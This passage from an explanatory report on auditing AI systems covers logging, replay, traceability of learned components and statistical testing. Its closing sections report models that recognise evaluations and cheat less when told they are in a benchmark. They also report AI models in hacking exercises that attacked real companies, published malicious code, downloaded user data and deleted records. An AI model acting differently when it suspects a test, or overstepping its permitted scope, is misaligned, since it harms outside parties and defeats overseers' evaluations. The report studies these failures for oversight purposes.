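| Policy text and version | Whether the agent read about the 60 days or invented them |
| Authority for the payment | Whether any human had the chance to stop it |
| The clerk's correction | How often the agent's refunds turn out to be wrong |

Storage is unlikely to be a good excuse for leaving any of these out. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, with eight routine entries each. Without the full inputs, an entry takes up about 500 bytes, or 4 kilobytes per conversation. The full inputs are much larger, because the model receives the shop's instructions and the whole conversation again each time. At 24 kilobytes per input and four inputs per conversation, they add 96 kilobytes. Over a year this comes to

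2,000 × 365 × (4 + 96) kilobytes = 73 gigabytes

which fits on a cheap memory stick. If one customer in five also sends a 2-megabyte photo of a damaged table, the photos add another 292 gigabytes, which is still manageable.

At this price the shop can store everything the model receives and needn't guess which parts will matter, which avoids much of the difficulty that ISO/IEC describe. If it had stored only selected fields and left out the policy text, it could have added that field after the clerk's discovery, but it could never have explained the refunds from January and February. A robot's manufacturer has a harder choice, because a single camera recording continuously at 5 megabits per second produces about 20 terabytes a year.

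The shop also controls its own log, whereas accident investigators take possession of an aircraft's recorder. If the dispute were about a refund that the agent had wrongly refused, the shop might be tempted to edit the entries. ISO/IEC list integrity checks as a possible part of logging. One common method uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes. The system calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

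hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing an entry from 1 March would then change every later fingerprint. The shop could still recalculate the whole chain, so it would need to send the latest fingerprint to somebody independent, perhaps once a day. This shows only that nobody altered the log afterwards, not that the entries were complete or true when the system wrote them.

### Why a log may not allow a replay

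With the full inputs, an investigator could rerun the agent on the same conversation without the Christmas policy. If the agent then refused the refund, the policy was probably why it granted the refund the first time.

To do this she needs the same model, which the shop's supplier may have updated or withdrawn by the time a customer complains. A shop that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could keep a copy of each version. She also needs the tools' original outputs, because the order database will by then show the customer's refund.

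The same model may give different answers to the same prompt. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally picks one partly at random. An investigator can turn off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. The result should then be identical every time.

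Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers sent the same request, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They got 80 different answers, even at a temperature of zero. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* notes that the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

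The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the upper line, the computer loses the 0.1 when adding it to a huge number. Real differences inside a model are far smaller, but they can change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally likely, and every later token depends on that choice.

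The order changes mainly because the load on the server varies, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Rounding alone doesn't explain it, since Thinking Machines showed that a graphics chip gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same multiplication. But a server processes requests from several customers in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The furniture shop's agent might therefore treat a customer slightly differently depending on how many other people were using the same service. The shop can't log this, because only its supplier knows the size of the batch.

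The researchers fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of operations no longer depends on the batch. The model then gave the same answer all 1,000 times, but it ran more slowly. In one test, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42. Given the slowdown, a supplier could reasonably offer exact replay for decisions about medical treatment but not for questions about furniture.

Without that remedy, replay is still useful as an experiment. Suppose the investigator runs the conversation 1,000 times with the Christmas policy and the agent grants the refund 940 times, then runs it 1,000 times without the policy and the agent grants the refund three times. She can be confident that the policy made the difference. But she can't use a replay to establish what the agent did on 1 March, so the log has to store every output and action as well as the inputs.

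### How privacy limits the log

The log most useful to an investigator also records people's lives in detail. The shop's customers give their names and addresses, and one may mention that she is returning the chair because she can't get out of it since her hip operation. Customers sending presents also give details about friends who have never dealt with the shop. European and British data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Keeping data for a possible investigation is a legitimate purpose, but it can't justify keeping everything forever.

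ISO/IEC's draft allows for de-identification, the removal of the link between the data and the person. The shop could replace each customer's name with a number and store the key that matches numbers to names separately and more securely. Free text is harder to clean, because a customer who describes her street and her operation may be recognisable without her name. Cleaning can also destroy evidence. If the agent refused refunds more often to customers with foreign names, a log without names would hide the pattern an investigator should look for.

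A sensible compromise is to keep different parts of the log for different periods. The shop might delete the full text of conversations after three months, since most customers who are going to complain will have done so by then. It could keep the amounts, dates, versions and policy numbers for several years, because these reveal little about anyone. When a customer complains, the shop should immediately exempt her conversation from deletion. If the system is high-risk and the text is part of its automatically generated log, the shop would normally have to keep the text for at least six months.

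The shop can also delete a conversation's text without breaking the chain of fingerprints, provided it calculates each link from a fingerprint of the conversation and not from the text itself. The system should add a secret random number to each message before fingerprinting it and delete that number together with the text, so that nobody can recover a short message by fingerprinting likely guesses and looking for a match.

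Data protection law can also help the customer see the log. She generally has a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, and most of the entries about her refund would qualify. Unlike a third party under ISO/IEC's draft, she doesn't have to promise to store the data securely. She can also ask the shop to erase her data, but the shop may refuse while it needs the entries to defend against a legal claim.

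## Can requirements be traced through a learned system?

A log can show what a system did, but not whether a requirement called for it. Engineers who build aircraft and cars use requirements traceability to answer that question. *Semantically Enhanced Software Traceability Using Deep Learning Techniques* (2018) uses the classic definition, the ability to follow the life of a requirement forwards and backwards. Engineers therefore need links from each requirement to its design, code and test, and from each piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

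### One requirement in ordinary code

Aviation authorities judge airborne software by the standard DO-178C. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure wouldn't affect safety. At the top three levels, developers must refine each high-level requirement into low-level requirements precise enough for a programmer to write the code without more information. They then link the high-level requirements, low-level requirements and code in both directions.

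ISO 26262, the standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, uses a similar chain. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a car that brakes for no reason, and derive requirements for the whole system and then for its software. Each safety requirement refers to the one it came from, the ones derived from it and the test that checks it.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete example of tracing requirements through a learned system. SMIRK is an emergency brake for a simulated car, and its main requirement is to brake if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Ordinary code calculates from the radar when the car would hit an object, and a neural network uses the camera to decide whether that object is a pedestrian.

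The radar code is easy to trace. For a pedestrian who is standing still, it comes down to one division:

time to collision = distance / speed of the car

SMIRK uses the camera once a pedestrian is less than four seconds away, which at 36 km/h (10 metres a second) means less than 40 metres. An engineer could give this rule a number, say REQ_123, and the programmer would write it in a comment above the function that calculates the time. A tester would check that, at that speed, the function responds at 39 metres but not at 41, and file both tests under REQ_123.

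If a reviewer finds a line that switches the function off below 10 km/h and has no requirement number, either somebody forgot to record a requirement or the car has a behaviour that nobody asked for. Under DO-178C, developers also look for such lines by running the tests they wrote from the requirements and checking for code that no test executed.

A traceability link is weak evidence on its own. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) describe a typical link as just a comment in the code, valuable because writing it makes someone think about why the code is there. *Semantically Enhanced Software Traceability Using Deep Learning Techniques* reports that links are often incomplete or inaccurate, even in safety-critical systems. Conventional traceability, the standard against which learned systems are compared, therefore works less well in practice than in theory.

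### Where the chain breaks

SMIRK's neural network is also required to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy, and to miss no more than 7 per cent of those within 50 metres. Both requirements apply to a pedestrian 40 metres away, but neither can be traced to a part of the network that recognises her, because no separate part does. The same weights help the network to recognise a woman at 40 metres, a child at 15 metres and an empty road.

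Aravantinos and Diehl explain why better engineering wouldn't make requirements traceable through a neural network. If engineers could break "recognise a pedestrian" down into low-level requirements, they could write the program themselves. Engineers use a neural network because decades of attempts to write the program by hand gave worse results.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, reviewed the objectives of DO-178C and concluded that a learned model can't meet those on traceability. The search for unexecuted code also fails, though less visibly. A neural network performs much the same operations on every image, so a single random picture can execute all of its code. Developers then get a perfect coverage score but learn nothing about unwanted behaviour, which comes from the weights rather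 than the code.

The effects of a change are also harder to limit in a learned component. If SMIRK's engineers raise the threshold from 4 seconds to 4.5, the links show which function to edit and which tests to repeat. But if the network misses people in yellow raincoats and the engineers retrain it, gradient descent can shift every weight, and the network may then miss people in grey coats whom it used to recognise. No link shows which requirements the change affected, so the engineers have to repeat all the network's tests.

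*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". "Statistical" here refers to the evidence, because engineers can show only that a network meets its requirement on a certain share of pictures. The network itself can still give the same answer to the same picture every time if its weights are fixed.

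Dmitriev and colleagues found a way for less critical systems, those at Level D, to comply with DO-178C. The standard doesn't ask for low-level requirements at that level, so a developer can write ordinary high-level requirements and test the trained model against them. This is legitimate, but it depends on that exemption, so it wouldn't help with a more critical system such as an emergency brake.

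### Requirements on data and operating conditions

Aravantinos and Diehl propose linking the requirement to the training data instead. Linking every picture to "recognise obstacles in urban areas" would not justify any particular picture, so they add a list of situations, such as roundabouts and one-way streets, and link each picture to one of these. A situation with a huge number of pictures is probably too broad, while one with hardly any is either too narrow or missing data.

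A safety conference rejected the paper in 2019. One reviewer objected that the list gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its requirement, and the reviewer was right. A network can train on 5,000 pictures of roundabouts and still fail to detect pedestrians at them. But the list does help developers notice that they have no pictures of roundabouts before the system is on the road.

Borg and colleagues drew up a table that links requirements for the network to requirements for its data. For example, it links the 93 per cent accuracy requirement to a requirement that the data include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. Other entries cover walking speed, viewing angle and partly hidden pedestrians. If the network did badly at 40 metres, an engineer could follow the links to the relevant pictures and count them, but the links don't extend into the network itself.

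The team also limited the requirements to a set of conditions, known as an operational design domain. SMIRK is for single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Failing to detect someone lying on the road would therefore breach no requirement. These limits make the requirements testable, but somebody has to make sure that the car stays within them.

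EASA's guidance on machine learning sets out a process based on data and operating conditions. Applicants define each parameter of the operating conditions, such as altitude or the brightness of a camera image, and trace it to the conditions for the wider system where applicable. They also set requirements for the data's origin, accuracy and completeness, and for tracing it through every processing step. They run the final test on a separate data set that they don't use in training.

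New requirements can appear during development, for instance when engineers discover during training that the network needs a camera with better contrast. EASA accepts that these may not trace back to any higher requirement, but it asks applicants to validate them and pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. This is sensible because it at least tells the safety assessors where the chain has a gap. The hardest link, from operating conditions to the neural network itself, gets less attention, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the guidance for offering limited help with tracing it.

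The guidance dates from March 2024 and isn't law. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations without a human present. Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply those specifications to particular areas of aviation.

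### A worked chain for a helicopter

The most detailed attempt to rebuild the traceability chain comes from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA. Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight, so operators add up cautious estimates for the airframe, crew, fuel and load. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) describes a neural network that estimates take-off weight from 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled twice a second.

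Nobody knows a formula that connects the inputs to the right output, so the team set a statistical requirement instead of specifying the output for each input. The average error had to stay below 3 per cent of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, and the network achieved 1.9 per cent. The team also required 99 per cent confidence that the true average lies within 5 per cent of the measured one. By one of its calculations, this took at least 1,811 test samples, and the team had 2,110.

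For a helicopter with a maximum weight of 5,000 kilograms, the requirement allows an average error of 150 kilograms. Because it covers only the average, a single estimate could be off by 600 kilograms, enough to matter to a pilot, without breaching it. The confidence figure also holds only if future flights resemble those in the test.

The links are much stronger after training. The program on the helicopter's computer must match the trained network's output bit for bit. Eight of the nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format passed this test. The ninth failed because it merged multiplication and addition into one instruction, which changed the rounding. The weights are stored in a separate file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, which the computer verifies before using the network. An inspector can therefore establish that the helicopter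 carries the network the team tested.

Keeping the weights in their own file also lets Valot and colleagues retrain the network without changing the records for the code. Those unchanged records slightly understate how much has changed, because a new file can alter every estimate. Dmitriev and colleagues had ruled out this approach four years earlier because DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, and they considered this impossible for a large network. To address the problem, Valot's helicopter team uses statistical tests and a mathematical check that the network's internal values stay within range. The team describes the result as a good starting point for certification, but no regulator has yet had to decide whether these checks are enough.

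The team worked from a draft called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft comes from EUROCAE and SAE International, two standards bodies that have been developing guidance on machine learning in aircraft since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives June 2026 as the target publication date, but by that month the target had moved to December, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. Supporting material is due later, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 for some of it.

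*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that regulators will accept the finished standard as a way to comply with their rules. However, the draft doesn't cover unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without being given the right answers. Valot and colleagues planned to use such a model to detect unfamiliar flight data, so the draft doesn't cover one of their main safeguards.

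### Records of training runs

To connect a data set with a finished model, developers need a record of the training run. Aravantinos and Diehl say this record should include the data, the network's architecture, the loss function, the learning rate, the random seeds, and the software and hardware versions. Together these should identify exactly one trained network. They also mention that developers easily lose track of which version of a data set they used.

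Version control is the least controversial part of the substitute for requirements tracing. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the existing aviation rules for it work for learned systems at every level of criticality, although very large data sets need special care.

Aravantinos and Diehl would also record the engineers' trial and error, since people can understand an engineer's decisions even when they can't understand the weights. Each version would link to the previous one and to the score it had to beat. For example, version 12 might have an extra layer because version 11 missed 9 per cent of pedestrians and version 12 missed only 7. Such a record would show that a change helped, but not why. The researchers admit that developers could cheat by delivering their last attempt and claiming it was their first.

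### Arguing that a system is safe

In cars, the main substitute for the missing traceability link is a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, is built around the safety case. Its third edition, from March 2023, was still the newest in mid-2026.

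The older car standards leave a gap that a safety case has to fill. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a network that misses a pedestrian may be working exactly as its developers built it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats even the two together as insufficient for self-driving cars, and adds UL 4600 and ISO 5083.

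Nobody can identify the weights in SMIRK that recognise a pedestrian, for example, so in its safety case the team gives several indirect reasons to trust them, including the data requirements, the test results and a "safety cage". The cage contains a second neural network that rejects images unlike the training data, and a set of rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground.

The rules are ordinary code, so an engineer can trace them. The second network has the same traceability gap as the first. Designers can therefore recover some traceability by putting as much as possible into ordinary code around the network, but they can't close the gap by adding another learned model.

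Tracing requirements through a learned system takes a lot of work. Borg and colleagues followed a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of evidence, even though their case involved only one pedestrian on an otherwise empty simulated road. Even a long argument can be wrong. UL's standard *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to its lists. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the reviewer is competent and independent.

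ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies the same approach to AI in ordinary production cars. It covers how to derive safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, and the evidence for a safety argument. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't cover in detail deep neural networks, the technique that SMIRK uses to recognise pedestrians. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. By February 2026, ISO had marked it for revision.

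### From a value to a requirement

IEEE 7000-2021 extends requirements traceability to ethics. Under this standard, a company asks the people a system will affect which values the system could help or harm. The company ranks the values, turns the important ones into requirements and records each step in a register, so a reviewer can trace a design feature back to the concern behind it. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes the method as a combination of innovation management, risk management and engineering.

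*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) illustrates the method with a telemedicine start-up, one of four case studies by the method's developers. In an invented example of such a service, a patient doesn't want her family to learn about her illness. The company records the value as privacy and requires that text messages never mention the reason for an appointment. A programmer changes the message template, and a tester books twenty appointments and reads the messages. Because the template is ordinary code, the company can trace the value through the requirement to the code change and the test.

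Fairness in the hiring tool is harder to turn into a requirement. The tool missed 18 per cent of suitable applicants aged 50 or over and 8 per cent of younger ones. If the company required these rates to differ by at most two percentage points, an engineer could check that. But the company could meet the requirement without helping any applicants, by making the tool miss 16 per cent of the younger ones.

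Choosing a numerical test of fairness also means choosing a definition of fairness. Suppose 3,200 of the 4,000 test applications came from younger people, of whom 1,350 were suitable (42 per cent), and 800 came from older people, of whom 250 were suitable (31 per cent). A perfect tool, which shortlisted all the suitable applicants and no others, would pass a test that compares how often it misses suitable applicants in each group, but fail one that requires it to shortlist the same share of each group. An older applicant who believes that recruiters have always underrated people like her has reason to prefer the second test. If the company adopts the first, the register will not show her objection unless it also records which tests the company rejected and why.

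SMIRK is a published example of how a value can narrow when it is turned into requirements. Borg and colleagues rate fairness as a high priority and say that it mainly affects the data requirements. One of these requires pictures of every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions. But the team took the types from the simulator's catalogue, which has boys but apparently no girls, and only male road workers. The data can therefore meet the requirement in full without including any girls.

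EASA's objective on unfair bias applies only to the extent that the bias could harm performance and safety, and EASA suggests that applicants comply by making their developers more aware of the problem. This limit is understandable for a safety regulator, but a cockpit system that recognized some pilots' accents less accurately might still meet the objective if it endangered no one.

A checkable requirement is still better than a value stated only in a brochure, because someone can show that the company broke the requirement. The register should record the original concern next to the test, so that a later reviewer can check whether passing the test still addresses that concern.

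### Questions that only the old link could answer

The table compares well-kept records for both kinds of system.

| Question | Ordinary code with trace links | Learned model with data and version records |
|---|---|---|
| Which version was running, and what went into it? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the developers prepare it for this situation? | Yes, from the requirements and tests | Yes, from the data and operating conditions |
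| Which requirements does a change affect? | Usually | Only by repeating the tests |
| Which part caused the failure? | Usually | No |
| Does it do anything that nobody asked for? | Often | Only if a test happens to reveal it |

The first two questions matter a great deal after an accident. If a car hits a child at dusk and its maker had trained the network only on pictures of adults at noon, the data records are enough to show what the maker neglected. The maker can also use them to decide what data to collect before retraining.

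The last question is the hardest to answer without the old link between code and requirements. SMIRK's operating conditions include overhead sun, so suppose its network had learned to detect pedestrians by the short shadows at their feet. The data would meet every requirement, the version records would be perfect, and the network would pass its tests, because every pedestrian in them casts such a shadow. In ordinary code, a reviewer would see a line that detects shadows, find no requirement for it and ask the programmer why it was there.

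## Can designers say in advance what a learned system will do?

An engineer could have discovered that the hypothetical emergency brake relied on shadows by testing it under a cloudy sky, but only if she had thought of that test. Designers find out what a trained model does mostly by running it, so how well they can predict its behavior depends on what they test.

It also matters whether they are stating an intention, reporting a measurement or giving a guarantee. The fictional furniture shop might say that its customer-service agent never refunds a chair returned after 30 days. If the shop has only written this rule into the agent's instructions, the claim states an intention. If the shop has tested the agent on 500 late returns and it refused them all, the claim is a slightly overconfident summary of a measurement. If the payment service, which is ordinary code, checks the dates itself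 and blocks late refunds whatever the agent decides, the shop can guarantee the claim. The agent that wrongly paid £85 on 1 March went against the shop's intention and might still have passed all 500 tests, but such a payment service would have blocked the payment.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose each late return has the same small chance p of ending in a wrong refund. The chance that n independent tests all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean results, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that would have produced them less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest p she can't rule out solves

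(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution for small p is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how often a system might fail after it passes every test: with 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about three divided by the number of tests. If a shop's refund agent passes 500 tests, it could still be granting as many as one in 167 late refund requests. To show a rate below one in a million, the shop would need about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

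Even if all 2,000 of the shop's daily conversations were about late returns, collecting three million would take more than four years. Simulating customers is quicker, but then another AI model has to check most of the results. If that model wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand, the staff would have 3,000 false alarms to read.

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years. This is one reason regulators also examine how developers wrote the software.

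Using the rule of three doesn't require understanding the model, so opacity is a poor excuse for not knowing about common failures. The rule also suggests a threshold for giving up on prediction, which the IEEE committee never set. A company that can run 3,000 tests should be able to predict failures that happen once in a hundred uses, but nobody can blame it for missing one that happens once in a million.

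A good overall result can hide a weakness in one kind of case, as with the hiring tool's average. If only 20 of the shop's 500 tests involved holiday policies, the upper bound for those cases is about 14 per cent.

### When tests stop resembling use

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of cases as real use. Rewording 500 old complaints a hundred times doesn't produce 50,000 independent tests, because the agent will tend to make the same mistake on every version of a complaint. Complaints from last summer also differ from the mix in real use, because none of them are about Christmas presents.

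Updates are another problem. When the shop's supplier changes the model, the 500 clean results describe a product that the shop no longer uses. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model more inclined to flatter and agree with users, contrary to OpenAI's published guidelines. OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted feedback signals. The shop should rerun its tests after each update, but it won't know to do so if the supplier updates the model without telling customers.

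The assumption fails completely for hostile users, because they don't pick their messages at random. A customer who wants a refund she isn't owed can try one wording after another until one works, then post it on a forum. A failure that one message in a million would trigger by accident may then happen every day.

For such users, the effort needed to break a system is a more useful measure than a failure rate. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measure how long they take to find a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats all of a model's safeguards. The UK government said in its announcement of AISI's first report on trends in AI that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. But the testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tried. The measured time also becomes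 out of date as soon as somebody publishes a quicker method.

### Published specifications of behaviour

Some AI companies publish long documents about how their models should behave. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, the Model Spec defines how the company wants its models to follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems towards.

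Both documents are therefore statements of intent. They describe behaviour and often the conditions for it, but not error rates, so they supply at most two of the three parts of a characterisation. They still help outsiders tell faults from intended behaviour. If a chatbot flatters its users and its maker has published nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the flattery is a fault or a sales technique. Because OpenAI had published its guidelines, anyone could see that the flattery in its GPT-4o update was a fault.

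Researchers have begun to supply the missing error rates. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six companies against three documents: the Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and the rules Google's DeepMind wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot. They divided the documents into 118 statements, for example that a model should be "rationally optimistic". For each statement, they used GPT-4.1 to generate situations that tested it, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. They kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all. A judge model then assessed whether each answer complied.

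For the main result, each company's own model judged compliance, on the reasoning that a company's models should at least satisfy its rules by that standard. Anthropic's model complied 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Google's figure is the least informative because DeepMind wrote the Sparrow rules for a different system. Averaging the verdicts of three companies' judges gave similar scores, so favouritism doesn't seem to explain much.

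The team selected prompts that would draw a range of good and bad answers, so the scores don't mean that OpenAI's model will break a rule in one conversation out of four. Some failures also resulted from flaws in the Model Spec. One of its statements says that a model that detects an emergency should give a disclaimer and generic safety advice, so the judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the person in danger presumably needed it.

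In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults. They drew pairs of values from a list of more than 3,000 that Claude models express, and used AI models to write over 410,000 requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, someone about to address a board of directors asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50 per cent. Twelve models answered the requests. The researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores.

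They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five complied in 76 per cent of 1,000 random scenarios, but in only 18 per cent of scenarios where OpenAI's models strongly disagreed. The share of scenarios in which all five failed rose from 1.1 to 5.1 per cent. When five models that share a specification give very different answers and none of them complies, the most likely explanation is that the specification contradicts itself or is unclear. Readers can't use a document that supports two answers to predict what the model will do for the hurried speaker.

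Zhang and colleagues used three models from different companies as judges, and any two of them agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, often because they read the same principle differently. An adherence rate of 76 per cent is hard to interpret if another competent judge might have given 60 or 90 per cent.

Newer models follow the rules more closely than older ones, but sometimes less closely than competitors' models do. *BMMS* (2026), a study from November, put models under pressure to break the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4o, which is sixteen months older than the December 2025 Model Spec used in the study, violated the Model Spec's hard constraints 41.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, violated them 31.7 per cent of the time. The rates were 22.0 and 23.2 per cent for two models whose makers had no part in writing the Model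 Spec, and about 19 per cent for two Claude models. All the models did better on Anthropic's constitution, so its rules may be easier to follow.

These rates come from tests designed to cause violations, so we can infer little from them about ordinary conversations. Under this pressure, OpenAI's models followed the Model Spec less closely than models from companies that didn't write it, although they ought to have followed it more closely if it characterised them in particular.

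OpenAI now has its own suite of adherence tests, which Guo and Wolfe introduced in March 2026. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that besides test results, outsiders can look at process evidence, meaning what a developer does to make its models follow the spec. It finds significant gaps in both kinds of evidence. A company could close much of the gap by publishing, for each rule and each version of a model, how often the model broke the rule and how hard the testers tried to make it do so. The furniture shop could publish the same information about its agent on a single page.

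### Models that notice the test

Volkswagen's diesel scandal of 2015 showed that a product can pass every test and people can still be misled by the results. The company's software detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose. Language models can pick up a similar ability to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because their training data contains a lot of writing about AI tests and test scenarios often look artificial. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The models could tell such evaluations from real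 use.

Later models seem to consider very often whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) contains the latest figures. In 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report.

By the rule of three, if testers see no failures in 3,000 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. But if the model behaved well in 96 per cent of those runs only because it suspected a test, only 120 runs are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to 2.5 per cent. This is the worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway.

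Anthropic has looked for signs that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during an audit, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test influenced a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of the audit transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company published neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is fair, because readers who don't know the direction can't tell whether to adjust the reported failure rates up or down.

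In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a developer who measured 7 per cent in an obvious test could be underestimating the rate in normal use by a factor of about five.

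They would also clearly depart from the constitution, in which Anthropic tells Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is testing it. This is one of the more valuable rules in the document, since tests of all the other rules depend on it.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in tests because their training had improved or because they recognised the tests. AISI has urged caution about its own results because models may know they are being tested and because it can try only a limited number of scenarios.

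A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse, because it may conclude that its actions can't hurt anyone. This became a serious problem in the summer of 2026.

### What Anthropic expected, and what happened

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking skills with exercises in which the model attacks a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of data. The models run without the usual safeguards against hacking, which would prevent them from doing the exercise. In the exercises at issue, which an outside partner built, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic expected the models to attack only simulated computers, but in four cases a configuration error had left the real internet accessible.

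Anthropic analysed the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it treated signs that the outside was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | Mostly explained them away as parts of a simulation |
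| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional one's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside company's systems | Took the internet for a replica, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

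In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, the company withdrew that claim and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models had said they believed.

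After the incident, Anthropic ran several experiments on Mythos 5. When shown the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the model judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly recognised the evidence as real only about 1 per cent of the time. Anthropic then restarted the model from points in the original record and added stronger hints that the internet was real. The model more often mentioned that the internet might be real, but was about as likely to continue. It abandoned its route to the public repository only when it received an explicit message that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

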